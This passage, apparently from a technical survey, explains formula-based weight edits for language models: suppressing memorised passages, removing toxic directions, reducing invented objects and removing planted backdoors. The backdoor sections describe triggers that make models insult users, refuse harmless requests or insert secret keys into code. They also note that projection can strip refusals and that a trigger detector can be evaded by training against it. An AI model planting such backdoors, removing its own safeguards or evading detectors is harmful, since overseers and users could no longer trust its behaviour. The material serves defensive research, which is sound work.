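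The realised fraction is closely associated with whether a passage resisted editing. Hakimi and colleagues applied the single-anchor version to 634 passages that OLMo-7B could reproduce. It produced an edit for 585 of them, which the researchers grouped by each edit's median realised fraction. In the last column, a passage counts as recoverable if any of 21 outputs, produced by several decoding methods, came close enough to the original.

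| Realised fraction | Passages | Recited under greedy decoding (%) | Recoverable by any method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 28 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 106 | 62.3 | 86.8 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 195 | 36.9 | 63.1 |
| 0.20 or more | 256 | 18.4 | 43.4 |

The first row matches the formula's prediction, since the edit cannot reverse a neuron's contribution when $c$ is below 0.048. The passages also differ between rows in their words, contexts and chosen neurons, so the association does not prove that low fractions cause the failures. A high fraction does not ensure suppression either, since 43% of passages in the last row remained recoverable.

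This pattern is a reason to choose positions adaptively. The fraction depends only on the output head, so an engineer can compute it for every vocabulary token before editing and avoid positions where the edit would be weak.

Few passages seem impossible to suppress. Nineteen of the 634 remained recoverable under three multi-anchor versions of OVE with a budget of five updates and under an older method, REVS, although all four methods had edited the weights for each one. When Hakimi and colleagues raised the suppression version's budget to 20 updates, it prevented recovery of 17 of the 19. They separately discuss passages that edits to feed-forward layers may never suppress.

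### REVS and its many small corrections

*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) aims to stop models from revealing private data such as email addresses. An address spans several tokens, and an attacker needs all of them, so REVS targets only the two rarest. In each layer whose output ranks a target token highly, it selects the most active neurons, then keeps those whose output vectors favour the token most.

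To edit a neuron's output vector $n$, REVS multiplies it by the output head to get a score for every token, replaces the target token's score with a low value, and converts the scores back into a vector with the pseudoinverse (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that is not square). It then checks the target token's new rank. If the rank is wrong, REVS adjusts the value and repeats. For Llama-3-8B, the goal was a rank of about 105,000 in a vocabulary of 128,256.

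Ashuach and colleagues explain that the repetition is necessary because the pseudoinverse introduces errors. Those errors are the shortfall that $c$ measures. Writing $\delta$ for the change in the target's score, one pass gives

$$(W_UW_U^T)^{-1}W_U\,\big(W_U^Tn + \delta\,\mathbf{1}_t\big) = n + \delta\,(W_UW_U^T)^{-1}u_t$$

which is OVE's update exactly. Both methods therefore move a neuron's vector along the same line. REVS deals with a low realised fraction by trying again until the rank is low enough, and by editing many neurons in many layers. OVE makes one large request of each neuron it selects and looks for tokens where most of the effect will get through.

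The original tests used REVS to remove 50 email addresses that Llama-3-8B had memorised. It scored 59.7 out of 100 on a measure that reaches 100 when at least one of the two target tokens falls outside the model's 100 most likely choices. The model could still produce 65.7% of the other addresses it had memorised. MEMIT, adapted to lower the probability of the target tokens, scored slightly higher on removal, at 63.6, but left the model able to produce only 24.8% of the other addresses.

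Web addresses were harder to remove selectively. REVS scored 78.2 on removal, but the model retained only 30.9% of the other memorised addresses, possibly because web addresses share many of their tokens. REVS did much better on invented social security numbers, which Ashuach and colleagues had taught the model by fine-tuning, scoring 98.9 on removal with 82.2% retained. A method that looks precise on planted secrets may therefore be less precise on data learned during ordinary training. Scores on MMLU, the general exam, hardly changed in any of the three tests, so it would not have revealed the loss of the other web addresses.

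### Results on OLMo-7B

Hakimi and colleagues compared the two methods on the 634 passages, restoring the original weights after each one. They also tested whether the edited model could still predict the suppressed tokens in other texts where those were the correct next tokens. OVE here means the multi-anchor version that suppresses tokens without promoting a substitute.

| Method | Updates per passage | Passages still recoverable (%) | Other contexts damaged (%) |
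|---|---|---|---|
| OVE, budget of 5 | about 5 | 24.45 | 19.31 |
| OVE, budget of 20 | up to 20 | 2.05 | 53.34 |
| REVS | about 376 | 32.02 | 4.06 |

With five updates, OVE left fewer passages recoverable than REVS did with about 75 times as many updates, but it damaged nearly five times as many of the other contexts in which the model needed the same tokens. The number of updates is therefore a poor guide to how much an edit disturbs the model, since one large change to an output vector can do more harm than many small ones. When OVE was allowed 20 updates, only 13 passages remained recoverable, but more than half of the other contexts were damaged.

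Individual failures can be extreme. One edit to suppress the token "de" lowered its probability after "Mishcon", the start of a London law firm's name, from about 93% to around $10^{-25}$. Hakimi and colleagues picked this example because the drop was so large, but the formula can cause such errors wherever an edited neuron is active.

OVE with a budget of five may be a reasonable choice for stopping a model from reciting one private letter. REVS looks safer if the passage contains words that the model has to use elsewhere. Neither method is better on both measures. These figures describe single edits, and the damage grows when an engineer applies many edits to the same model.

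OVE's advantage over REVS also did not carry over to the three other models in the study, SmolLM-360M, OLMo-1B and Llama-2-7B. The realised fraction may partly explain this. If the output head has full rank, the fractions for all tokens add up to the length of the residual stream, so their average is that length divided by the vocabulary size, which is 0.081 for OLMo-7B, 0.041 for OLMo-1B and 0.020 for SmolLM-360M. At strength 20, an edit to an average token in either of the smaller models could not reverse a neuron's contribution. The explanation fails for Llama-2-7B, whose smaller vocabulary raises its average to 0.128, so something else must also be involved. A company considering OVE would need to test it on its own model.

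As with GROM, suppressing tokens does not determine what the model writes instead. One of the passages, from the United States Constitution, describes debts as being "as valid against the United States under this Constitution". After an OVE edit, the model continued with "the Assignment, shall be as valid against the Assignee", which keeps the legal phrasing but loses the original meaning. Promoting the end-of-text token made the model stop after one word. Promoting asterisks had no effect, and the model recited the original. In another case, promoting the model's second choice made it print an ellipsis at all 20 positions, which prevents recitation but is output few users would want.

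### Checking that a passage was memorised

The first version of the paper reported much higher success rates. It counted 85.7% of its edits as successful, using up to five neurons per passage and the end-of-text token as the substitute. The revised version differs mainly in how it selects passages and tests for recovery.

Hakimi and colleagues originally collected 6,831 passages using teacher forcing. They gave OLMo-7B the true text up to each position, recorded its guess for the next token, and kept a passage if the guesses overlapped enough with the real continuation. This method can search ten million sentences with little compute, but it corrects the model after every mistake. When a model writes freely, each wrong token becomes part of the text it continues from. If a model had an independent 95% chance of guessing each token correctly, it would write all 20 tokens correctly in only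 36% of attempts.

When the model wrote freely, it reproduced only 634 of the 6,831 candidates, or about 9%. Most of the original successes were therefore changes to text that the model would not have recited anyway. The first version also counted an edit as successful if the new continuation differed sufficiently from the old one, which is a much easier test than showing that nobody can extract the passage. Its comparison between zeroing and rewriting is still some evidence of how strongly each intervention changes a prediction, since both used the same passages and neurons, but neither success rate measures the removal of memorised text.

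### Recovery under different decoding methods

The standard test for memorisation uses greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), a paper on removing attention heads, still counts a passage as memorised only if the greedy output matches it exactly. Most chatbots instead sample each token from the model's probabilities, so a user who asks again may get a different answer.

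Greedy decoding can miss a memorised passage because of a single token. In an example from *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation, then chose the wrong token because the correct one was only the second most likely. Random sampling produced the entire continuation with a probability of 16.2%.

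In unedited models, the choice of decoder usually matters less. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared greedy decoding with beam search, which extends several partial continuations at once and keeps the most probable ones. The amount of memorised text the two methods found differed by just under 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 at most.

The gap was much larger after editing. Of the 585 passages that the single-anchor version of OVE edited, greedy decoding still reproduced 36%, while 61% appeared in at least one of the 21 outputs. Some of the difference arises because those outputs include random samples as well as beam search. But this kind of edit also causes greedy decoding to miss memorised text, because it lowers the probability of one token and leaves the model's knowledge of the rest of the passage largely intact. Any decoding method that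 gets past that token can then reproduce the rest.

For one of the passages, from *Paradise Lost*, an edit that promoted the end-of-text token made greedy decoding stop at once, but a beam search that kept five continuations still recovered all 20 tokens. REVS appeared more effective than OVE under greedy decoding alone, but OVE appeared more effective when beam search was included.

Models fine-tuned to forget show the same weakness. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked such models the same question many times and scored the most revealing answer. Once sampling produced the first sensitive token, the models assigned high probability to the tokens after it. One MUSE News question was which number would replace bus route 666. With greedy decoding, three unlearned models gave irrelevant answers, but each produced the correct number, 669, in at least one of 64 samples.

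That example needs careful interpretation, because a model retrained without the article also produced 669 in one of its 64 samples. A short answer can appear by chance, and more samples make that more likely. Twenty tokens of Milton are very unlikely to appear by chance, so repeated sampling is a fairer test for long passages than for short facts.

Even 21 outputs can miss a good deal. If each sample reproduces a passage with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples does so is

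$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Twenty samples give about a 95% chance of seeing a passage at least once if it appears one time in seven, but only an 18% chance if it appears one time in a hundred. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculate that a 95% chance of seeing the rarer passage requires about 300 samples. The 24.45% figure for OVE is therefore a lower bound on what a persistent user could recover.

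Multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each true token, given the true text before it, yields the exact chance that it recites the passage word for word. This takes one run of the model, so it needs less compute than sampling. Like the original selection of passages, it uses teacher forcing, but it keeps the probabilities instead of counting correct guesses, so it does not overstate memorisation in the same way.

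Near copies are harder to count because a long passage has very many slight variations. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues found that an early Llama model produced the exact text 14.3% of the time. Including two close variants, one of them the greedy output, raised the total to 35.8%. Their method uses beam search to find the most probable variants and adds up their probabilities. The sum is a guaranteed minimum for the total probability of exact and near copies, and finding it takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples. For OLMo 2 32B, the method raised the share of Wikipedia passages found to be extractable from 1.42% to 2.57%.

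The tests of OVE allow for near copies, but they need a cut-off for how close an output must be to count as recovery. For the passage from the Constitution, the closest of the 21 outputs after suppression scored 0.649 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that is 1 for an exact copy. Hakimi and colleagues counted that passage as not recovered, though a copyright holder might disagree with that judgement for a similarly close output.

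## Removing a direction from the weights: toxic language and backdoors

OVE and REVS start from a list of tokens that the model should not produce. No such list exists for abusive language, which can follow almost any prompt and take many forms. Abusive language also has no subject whose name could supply a key. A projection on the output side of the matrix needs neither a list nor a key, because it removes a direction from everything the layer writes to the residual stream.

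### Deleting one component of every output

Let $v$ be a vector of length 1 in the unwanted direction. The edited matrix is

$$W' = (I - vv^T)\,W = W - v\,(v^TW)$$

For any input $x$, the new output has no component along $v$, because

$$v^TW'x = v^TWx - (v^Tv)\,v^TWx = 0$$

The projection leaves the components perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. It makes the smallest change $P$ to $W$ that removes the component along $v$, so it solves the constrained least-squares problem of minimising $\|P\|^2$ subject to $v^T(W+P) = 0$.

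Like ROME's edit, this edit is a column times a row. ROME's row comes from the key for one subject, so its edit acts on inputs that resemble that key. Here the row is $v^TW$, which gives the amount the layer writes along $v$ for a given input, and the edit subtracts exactly that amount. This edit uses no forget keys, so it cannot fail as LUNAR's detector did when it missed forgotten material in a new form.

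The disadvantage is that the engineer cannot exempt any input from the edit. For an input $x$ from ordinary text, the matrix's output changes by $|v^TWx|$, so the harm depends on how large this quantity is across ordinary text. The guarantee covers only the edited matrix. Attention and the unedited layers can still add a component along $v$ to the residual stream, which may already have one before the edited layer.

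### Finding the toxic directions

ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which Uppaal and colleagues published in 2024, finds its directions from pairs of sentences. They used data from Lee and colleagues, who had taken ordinary sentences from Wikipedia and generated a toxic counterpart for each. Uppaal and colleagues ran the model on both sentences of a pair and recorded one vector per sentence at each layer. They assume that these vectors have the form

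$$x_i^+ = a_i^+\mu + Bf_i + c_i + \text{noise}, \qquad x_i^- = a_i^-\mu + c_i + \text{noise}$$

where $x_i^+$ is the toxic sentence, $\mu$ is a direction for very frequent words, the columns of $B$ are the toxic directions, and $c_i$ is the topic that the two sentences share. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels the topic. In practice it cancels only partly, because the pairs diverge in content as well as tone. One ordinary sentence describes a short film that turns into a series of interviews, and its counterpart describes a fire in a rubbish dump.

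The difference still contains $(a_i^+ - a_i^-)\mu$, which has nothing to do with toxicity. The centring step removes it. If the rows of $T_0$ are the differences and $\mu$ is the average vector of the ordinary sentences, the centred matrix is

$$T = T_0\left(I - \frac{\mu\mu^T}{\|\mu\|^2}\right)$$

For example, suppose the first coordinate encodes frequent words, the second encodes toxicity, and every difference is $(3, 1)$. Their shared direction is then about $(0.95, 0.32)$. Projecting it out turns an ordinary output of $(1, 0)$ into $(0.1, -0.3)$, so the layer loses 90% of its signal for frequent words. Centring first changes each difference to $(0, 1)$, and projecting out that direction leaves $(1, 0)$ unchanged.

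Real differences do not all point the same way, so Uppaal and colleagues apply a singular value decomposition to $T$. This yields perpendicular unit vectors $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, where $v_1$ is the direction along which the rows of $T$ have the largest total squared component, $v_2$ is the best remaining direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They keep the first $k$ and edit the down-projection:

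$$W' = \Big(I - \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_iv_i^T\Big)\,W$$

To see what the directions encode, they multiplied each one by the output head and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. In layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, these were commas and words such as "the" for $\mu$, swearwords for the first two singular vectors, and topical words such as "disclaimer" and "globalization" for the third and fourth. They therefore used only the first two singular vectors ($k = 2$) for this model. For larger models they used $k = 10$, chosen by cross-validation. They warn that a poor choice of singular vectors can badly damage a model.

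### Less toxicity, slightly worse prose

Uppaal and colleagues edited the upper layers (15 to 24) of GPT-2 medium, gave the model prompts that tend to provoke abuse, and scored the continuations with an automatic classifier. They also measured perplexity on ordinary text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. They compared the edit with direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained on the same kind of pairs.

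| Method | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.0 | 29.7 |
| DPO, 500 pairs | 37.6 | 29.8 |
| DPO, 2,000 pairs | 36.4 | 29.9 |
| ProFS, 50 pairs | 30.6 | 31.4 |
| ProFS, 500 pairs | 26.8 | 32.5 |
| ProFS, 500 pairs, no centring | 9.9 | 94.9 |

The edit without centring scored lowest for toxicity only because it broke the model, which then wrote nonsense. Using the same 500 pairs, ProFS with centring reduced toxicity about twice as much as DPO and took 16 seconds instead of 187. However, it raised perplexity by 9%, whereas DPO hardly changed it. The damage may be smaller in larger models. In four models of 6 to 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven language tests changed by less than one percentage point, going up in two models and down in two.

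Other methods can reduce toxicity further. DExperts, which uses additional models to adjust each token's probability during generation, lowered it to 13.9%. However, its text was much less fluent, and the additional models have to run whenever the main one does.

A model edited with ProFS can still produce swearwords. When Uppaal and colleagues asked an edited Mistral-7B about the origin of a swearword, it answered at length and included the word. ProFS changes only the feed-forward layers, so attention may have copied the word from the prompt.

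### Why wrong labels do no harm

People often disagree about what counts as toxic, so any dataset of toxicity labels will contain errors. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the labels on half of their 500 pairs, toxicity after DPO was 51.4%, higher than in the unedited model. After ProFS it was 28.2%, almost the same as with correct labels.

The reason is that swapping the labels of a pair changes its row in $T$ from $t_i$ to $-t_i$, and the singular vectors depend only on

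$$T^TT = \sum_i t_it_i^T$$

where the two minus signs cancel. The small remaining change comes from $\mu$, which now averages some toxic sentences.

If swapping the labels makes no difference, the labels contribute almost nothing, and the method removes whatever most strongly distinguishes the two sentences of a pair. Toxic sentences differ from Wikipedia prose in more than toxicity. The second singular vector in layer 14 favoured "really" and "kinda" along with the swearwords, so the edit probably removes some informality too. The robustness argument also doesn't cover pairs in which neither sentence is toxic, which add a different kind of noise.

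Uppaal and colleagues also present ProFS as a denoised version of one step of DPO. They consider a simplified model in which the probability of token $y$ is proportional to $\exp(e_y^TWx)$, with $e_y$ the output head's row for that token. The first gradient of the DPO objective is then proportional to

$$\sum_i \Big(e_{y_i^+}(x_i^+)^T - e_{y_i^-}(x_i^-)^T\Big)$$

The gradient contains the toxic directions because $x_i^+$ does, but they are mixed with frequent words, topics and noise. DPO has to average the noise away over many examples, whereas the singular value decomposition extracts the shared directions directly.

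The derivation does not quite match the edit, because the toxic directions from $x_i^+$ appear on the input side of $W$ in the gradient, but ProFS deletes them on the output side. Uppaal and colleagues' direct measurement is more convincing. They computed the first DPO gradient for the down-projections of GPT-2 and found that the toxic directions accounted for much more of its output side than of a random matrix, especially in later layers and with more examples. But this covers only the first step, and Lee and colleagues found that a complete run of DPO on the same model barely moved the toxic output vectors, which ProFS changes directly.

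*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) still uses ProFS as its representative example of editing a model's weights by formula. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), one of the newer variants, replaces each layer's separate toxic directions with one set shared by all layers. This set usually covers less than 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, and the paper reports lower toxicity than ProFS with stable perplexity. According to *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), GloSS scores each candidate direction by its overlap with toxic vocabulary before combining the candidates. This restores some of the information that ProFS loses when it discards the labels.

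### Invented objects in descriptions of pictures

Models that describe pictures often mention objects that are not there. *Nullu* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the same construction to this problem. Each pair combines one image with two captions, one accurate and one to which GPT-3.5 added plausible but absent objects. The method omits the centring step and projects four directions out of layers 16 to 32.

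The share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 20.4% to 15.2% in LLaVA-1.5, from 32.4% to 21.4% in MiniGPT-4 and from 22.9% to 15.6% in mPLUG-Owl2. A measure of caption quality hardly changed. The result depends on how many directions are removed. In LLaVA-1.5, removing two left the share at 20.2%, and removing eight reduced it only to 17.8%.

A projection of this kind cannot distinguish an invented chair from a real one if the model writes both along the same direction. Akl, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *HIME*, show a photograph of a bedroom in which the unedited model invents a chair and a couch. After the full projection, the description no longer includes the invented chair, but it also omits the bed. Their remedy is to remove only part of the component:

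$$W' = \Big(I - s\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_iv_i^T\Big)\,W$$

At $s = 0$ nothing changes, and $s = 1$ gives the full projection. Each layer has its own $s$, which is larger where the layer's attention patterns differ less between accurate and invented captions. In MiniGPT-4, using layer-specific values reduced the share of captions with invented objects to 16.8%, a clear improvement on the full projection. In mPLUG-Owl2, the share was 15.4%, practically the same as with the full projection. These are reductions of 48% and 33% from the unedited models, well below the average of 61.8% that Akl and colleagues claim. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model that invents fewer objects even without editing, the share fell from 8.4% to 6.0%.

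### Backdoors that overlap with refusals

Someone who can add examples to a model's training data can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) remove such backdoors with NEEDLE, a projection method. They planted three kinds of backdoor in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. One made the model answer "You are stupid!", another made it refuse harmless requests, and the third made it insert a secret key into any code it wrote. They paired each kind with each of two triggers, the word "BadMagic" somewhere in the prompt and a sentence at the start stating the current year, which gave twelve backdoored models.

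The backdoor's effect extends over the whole response, so an edit in the style of ROME may not suit it, even though the trigger has a recognisable key. When Kim and colleagues estimated a direction from the last token of the prompt alone and projected it out of Gemma, the insulting backdoor still worked every time. Projecting out a direction averaged over all the response tokens reduced the backdoor's success rate to 5.5%.

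To find this direction, they ran the model on 100 prompts with and without the trigger and took the difference between the average vectors. As in ProFS, they then removed the component along the average vector for ordinary responses. The resulting direction promotes tokens that match the attack, such as "stupid" and "idiots" for the insulting backdoor and "KEY" and "PRIVATE" for the code backdoor.

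Projecting out the insulting backdoor's direction also weakened Gemma's refusals, because that direction overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. The share of harmful requests that Gemma answered harmfully rose from 47.5% to 61.5%. The same operation can also strip a model's safeguards, since the algebra works whether or not the deleted behaviour is undesirable.

### Deriving an edit that leaves refusals alone

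NEEDLE therefore adds a second hard constraint. Let $b$ be the backdoor direction, and let the columns of $R$ be four perpendicular unit vectors that capture how refusals differ from compliant answers. The edit $P$ should be the smallest one that satisfies

$$b^T(W + P) = 0, \qquad R^T(W + P) = R^TW$$

The second condition says that $R^TP = 0$, so every column of $P$ must be perpendicular to the refusal directions. Split $b$ into a part inside their span, $RR^Tb$, and a part perpendicular to it,

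$$u = (I - RR^T)\,b$$

The first part contributes nothing to $b^TP$, so the backdoor condition becomes $u^TP = -b^TW$. The smallest matrix that satisfies this has all its columns along $u$, which gives

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^TW)}{\|u\|^2}$$

Both conditions are easy to check with two coordinates. Let $b = (0.6, 0.8)$ and let the only protected direction be $(1, 0)$. Then $u = (0, 0.8)$ and $\|u\|^2 = 0.64$. Suppose that the layer's old output for some input is $(2, 1)$. Its component along $b$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, so the edit subtracts

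$$\frac{2}{0.64}\,(0,\ 0.8) = (0,\ 2.5)$$

and the new output is $(2, -1.5)$. Its component along $b$ is $1.2 - 1.2 = 0$, so the layer no longer writes along the backdoor direction. The first coordinate is still 2, so the refusal component has not changed. The ordinary projection would have given $(0.8, -0.6)$, which also has no component along $b$ but has lost 60% of its refusal component.

Protection makes the edit larger. The ordinary projection moved this output by a distance of 2, and NEEDLE moved it by 2.5. In general, if $\rho$ is the cosine between $b$ and the protected directions, then $\|u\| = \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$, and the change is larger than the ordinary projection's by a factor of

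$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

This is 1.25 for $\rho = 0.6$, about 2.3 for 0.9 and about 7.1 for 0.99. At $\rho = 1$ the constraints contradict each other unless the layer already writes nothing along $b$.

The extra movement changes what the layer writes in another direction. A layer output of $(1, 0)$, which is pure refusal in this example, becomes $(1, -0.75)$, because the layer must now use that other direction to cancel the backdoor component of every legitimate refusal. Whether this matters depends on what the model uses the other direction for, which the formula doesn't account for.

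### Correcting the drift between layers

The derivation protects each layer's refusal component only if that layer's input stays the same. NEEDLE edits the attention output matrix and the down-projection in each of layers 12 to 34, so edits to early layers change the inputs to later ones. The refusal components in those later layers can then change even though every edit satisfies its constraints.

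Kim and colleagues therefore work upwards from layer 12. After editing a layer, they run the model on a set of harmful and harmless prompts and compare its residual stream with that of the unedited model. For token position $i$, let $d_i$ hold the four differences along the refusal directions, and let $z_i$ be the input to the down-projection. They look for a matrix $C$ that predicts the missing amounts from the inputs:

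$$\min_C \; \sum_i \|Cz_i - d_i\|^2 + \lambda\|C\|^2$$

The solution is $C = DZ^T(ZZ^T + \lambda I)^{-1}$, where the columns of $Z$ and $D$ are the vectors $z_i$ and $d_i$. The ridge penalty $\lambda$ is necessary because there are fewer recorded positions than neurons.

Adding the missing amounts straight along the refusal directions would bring back some of the backdoor, since the directions overlap. NEEDLE instead adds $VC$ to the down-projection, where

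$$V = R - \frac{u\,(b^TR)}{\|u\|^2}$$

In the example, $V = (1, -0.75)$. This restores one unit of refusal, and its component along $b$ is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. The equations are exact for Qwen, but the correction for Gemma relies on a linear approximation because Gemma normalises the feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the residual stream.

Tests on the insulting backdoor in Gemma, with "BadMagic" as the trigger, suggest that protecting all four directions matters much more than the correction.

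| Edit | Attack success (%) | Increase in harmful responses (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor direction removed, no protection | 5.5 | 14.0 |
| One refusal direction protected | 2.0 | 11.6 |
| Four protected, no correction | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Four protected, with correction | 3.0 | 5.8 |

The correction accounts for less than one percentage point, or about seven of the 749 harmful requests in the test. LASSO, which favours solutions with many zeros, did slightly better than the ridge penalty here (5.2 points) and slightly worse on Qwen, so the choice of regression seems unimportant.

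A single refusal direction protects so little because the backdoor mostly overlaps with the other three. For the insulting backdoor in Gemma, the cosine between the backdoor direction and the main refusal direction averaged 0.11 over the edited layers, compared with 0.40 for all four refusal directions.

### How well NEEDLE removes backdoors

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four methods based on fine-tuning. SFT trains the model on 100 clean examples, and OSFT uses the same examples with the trigger inserted into each prompt. CROW adds a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring layers. BD-VAX compares clean models with deliberately backdoored ones to find suspicious components, then suppresses those components and fine-tunes the model. The table shows averages over six backdoors per model. "Capability" is the relative loss on general tests, where a negative number is an improvement.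 "Harmful" is the change in the share of harmful responses, in percentage points.

| Method | Gemma: attack success (%) | Capability loss (%) | Harmful | Qwen: attack success (%) | Capability loss (%) | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | – | – | 99.1 | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7 | 0.5 | +4.0 | 5.0 | 0.7 | −3.7 |
| SFT | 69.3 | −0.8 | +1.4 | 65.4 | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| OSFT | 29.4 | −0.7 | +6.0 | 29.6 | −1.9 | +3.4 |
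| CROW | 5.0 | 14.8 | +19.8 | 63.3 | 4.5 | +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6 | −1.6 | +6.5 | 27.8 | −3.9 | +1.4 |

NEEDLE has the lowest attack success on both models and reduces capability only slightly. It also changes the model's predictions on clean prompts far less than fine-tuning does. The apparent safety improvement on Qwen comes from a single backdoored model, in which harmful responses fell by 28.5 points. In the others, they rose by an average of 1.2 points.

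OSFT is the fairest comparison, because it is the only other method here that uses the trigger. Its averages combine very different results for two groups of backdoors. On the eight models with insulting or refusing backdoors, OSFT reduced attack success to 1% or less, and beat NEEDLE on seven of them. On the four with code backdoors, attacks succeeded at least 84% of the time after OSFT, but never after NEEDLE. However, Kim and colleagues trained OSFT on general instructions for every backdoor, while they gave NEEDLE coding prompts for the code backdoors. Those backdoors respond only to coding requests, so OSFT might do much better if it were trained on coding examples.

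NEEDLE also cut the success rate of an insulting backdoor in the larger Gemma-3-12B from 100% to 0.5%, with no change in harmful responses. It cut the success rates of similar backdoors in two models to 5% and 2% when the attacker had trained all the weights rather than a small LoRA update.

### Backdoors that cause refusals

NEEDLE does worst on backdoors that make the model refuse harmless requests. Attack success after the edit was 0% and 6.5% for the two triggers in Gemma, and 11.5% and 15.5% in Qwen. The edit has to stop the refusals that the trigger causes while protecting the directions the model uses for all refusals. In Qwen, the average cosine between the backdoor direction and the four refusal directions was 0.86, so about a quarter of the backdoor direction's squared length lies outside the protected span. At that angle, the edit is about twice the size of an ordinary projection.

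Finding the direction also takes more care with this kind of backdoor. The model refuses triggered prompts but not ordinary ones, so subtracting the average activations of its responses would mostly measure refusal. Kim and colleagues instead took the model's ordinary response to each prompt and ran that same text after both versions of the prompt, so that only the trigger differed.

OSFT removed these backdoors almost completely, leaving an attack success rate of 0.5% in all four models. But it raised the average share of harmful responses from 4% to 21%, compared with 9% after NEEDLE. A company that cares more about preventing harmful answers than about occasional unwarranted refusals would have reason to choose NEEDLE here.

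### The trigger has to be known

NEEDLE works only if somebody has already identified the trigger and knows how it enters the prompt, because the method computes $b$ from responses that can't be produced without the trigger. Kim and colleagues call this their main limitation and leave detection to other methods. They also tested only artificial backdoors with a clear link between trigger and response.

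*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) offers a candidate for the detection step, a method that looks for triggers without running the suspect model. It compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, and checks whether that effect is unusual compared with a few clean fine-tuned models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", that token was "ledger", so an engineer would still have to work out the rest of the phrase.

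Using NEEDLE with Khilar's detector requires a copy of the original model, which NEEDLE alone does not need. Attackers who know about the detector can also defeat it. When Khilar added the detector's score to the training objective as a penalty, the detector failed on all eight models trained this way, and the backdoors still worked every time. The detector does not show where to edit either, since restoring all the weights it had examined to their original values left an attack success rate of 97%.

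Another approach finds the directions from the weights instead of from triggered prompts. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect model's weight changes with those of a nearly clean reference, made by briefly fine-tuning the original pretrained model on a small set of clean samples. It then removes the suspicious directions with a single projection. The method works without knowledge of the trigger but requires the pretrained model and some trustworthy data, which are easier to get when the suspect model is a modified copy of a public one.

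## Repairing toxic continuations under inequality constraints

ProFS and NEEDLE delete a direction from a layer's entire output, so they also change text that would have been harmless. FORGE, which Hsu and colleagues published in October 2026, repairs one toxic continuation at a time. It finds the token where the toxicity begins and requires only that an acceptable token outscore the toxic ones there. This constraint is looser than an exact target, but the smallest edit that meets it can no longer be computed with a single formula.

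### From equations to inequalities

Let $h$ be the residual stream entering the output head. Suppose that an acceptable token $j$ has a logit of 4 and a toxic token $t$ has a logit of 5. The engineer wants $j$ to lead by 0.1, so it falls short by $s = 1.1$. The smallest edit to the head splits the work between the two tokens' rows:

$$\Delta w_j = \frac{s\,h}{2\|h\|^2}, \qquad \Delta w_t = -\frac{s\,h}{2\|h\|^2}$$

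This moves the logits to 4.55 and 4.45. A second toxic token with a logit of 4.4 would already be low enough and would need no change. If its logit were 4.8, it would have the highest logit after this edit. The smallest edit that handles both toxic tokens changes three rows, raising $j$ to about 4.67 and lowering both toxic tokens to about 4.57.

The right formula therefore depends on which inequalities are binding, meaning that the solution meets them with nothing to spare. If the engineer knew the binding ones in advance, the rest would be linear algebra. But $n$ inequalities have $2^n$ possible binding sets, and each repair in FORGE involves several hundred inequalities. The engineer instead gives a numerical solver the quadratic programme

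$$\min_a \; \tfrac12\|a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ca \ge b$$

where $a$ lists the changes to the weights, and each row of $C$, with its entry in $b$, states one inequality. The problem has exactly one smallest solution, or none if the inequalities contradict each other.

### WARP and the problem with inner layers

The same group had already used a quadratic programme to repair text classifiers. In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited two small transformers, BERT and DistilBERT, to correct their errors on texts whose wording an attacker had altered. The edited model had to favour the correct class for each of these texts by a margin of at least 1, and keep each text in a retain set in its class by a margin of at least 0.3.

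The last matrix of a two-class classifier has only two rows, which leaves little room for many constraints. WARP therefore edits the 768-by-768 matrix before it. A nonlinearity $\sigma$ follows that matrix, so the gap between the correct class $y$ and its rival $k$ is

$$(w_y - w_k)\cdot\sigma(Wv + b)$$

plus a constant, where $v$ is the input to the edited matrix $W$, and this gap is not linear in $W$. WARP replaces $\sigma$ with a straight line that has the same slope at the current value, solves the problem, recomputes the slopes and solves again, for four to six rounds in the tests. On a sentiment task, 2 of DistilBERT's 800 retained texts and 14 of BERT's still ended just below the required margin, although their classes did not change.

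WARP corrected every text in its repair sets. On other attacked texts, accuracy rose from about 23% to between 65% and 69% on the sentiment task, but only from 37% to 44% and from 39% to 48% on a task about whether one sentence implies another. These gains were larger than those from fine-tuning. The procedure still used gradients, because Hsu and colleagues first briefly fine-tuned the edited layer and the classification head to make the class scores more sensitive to the edit.

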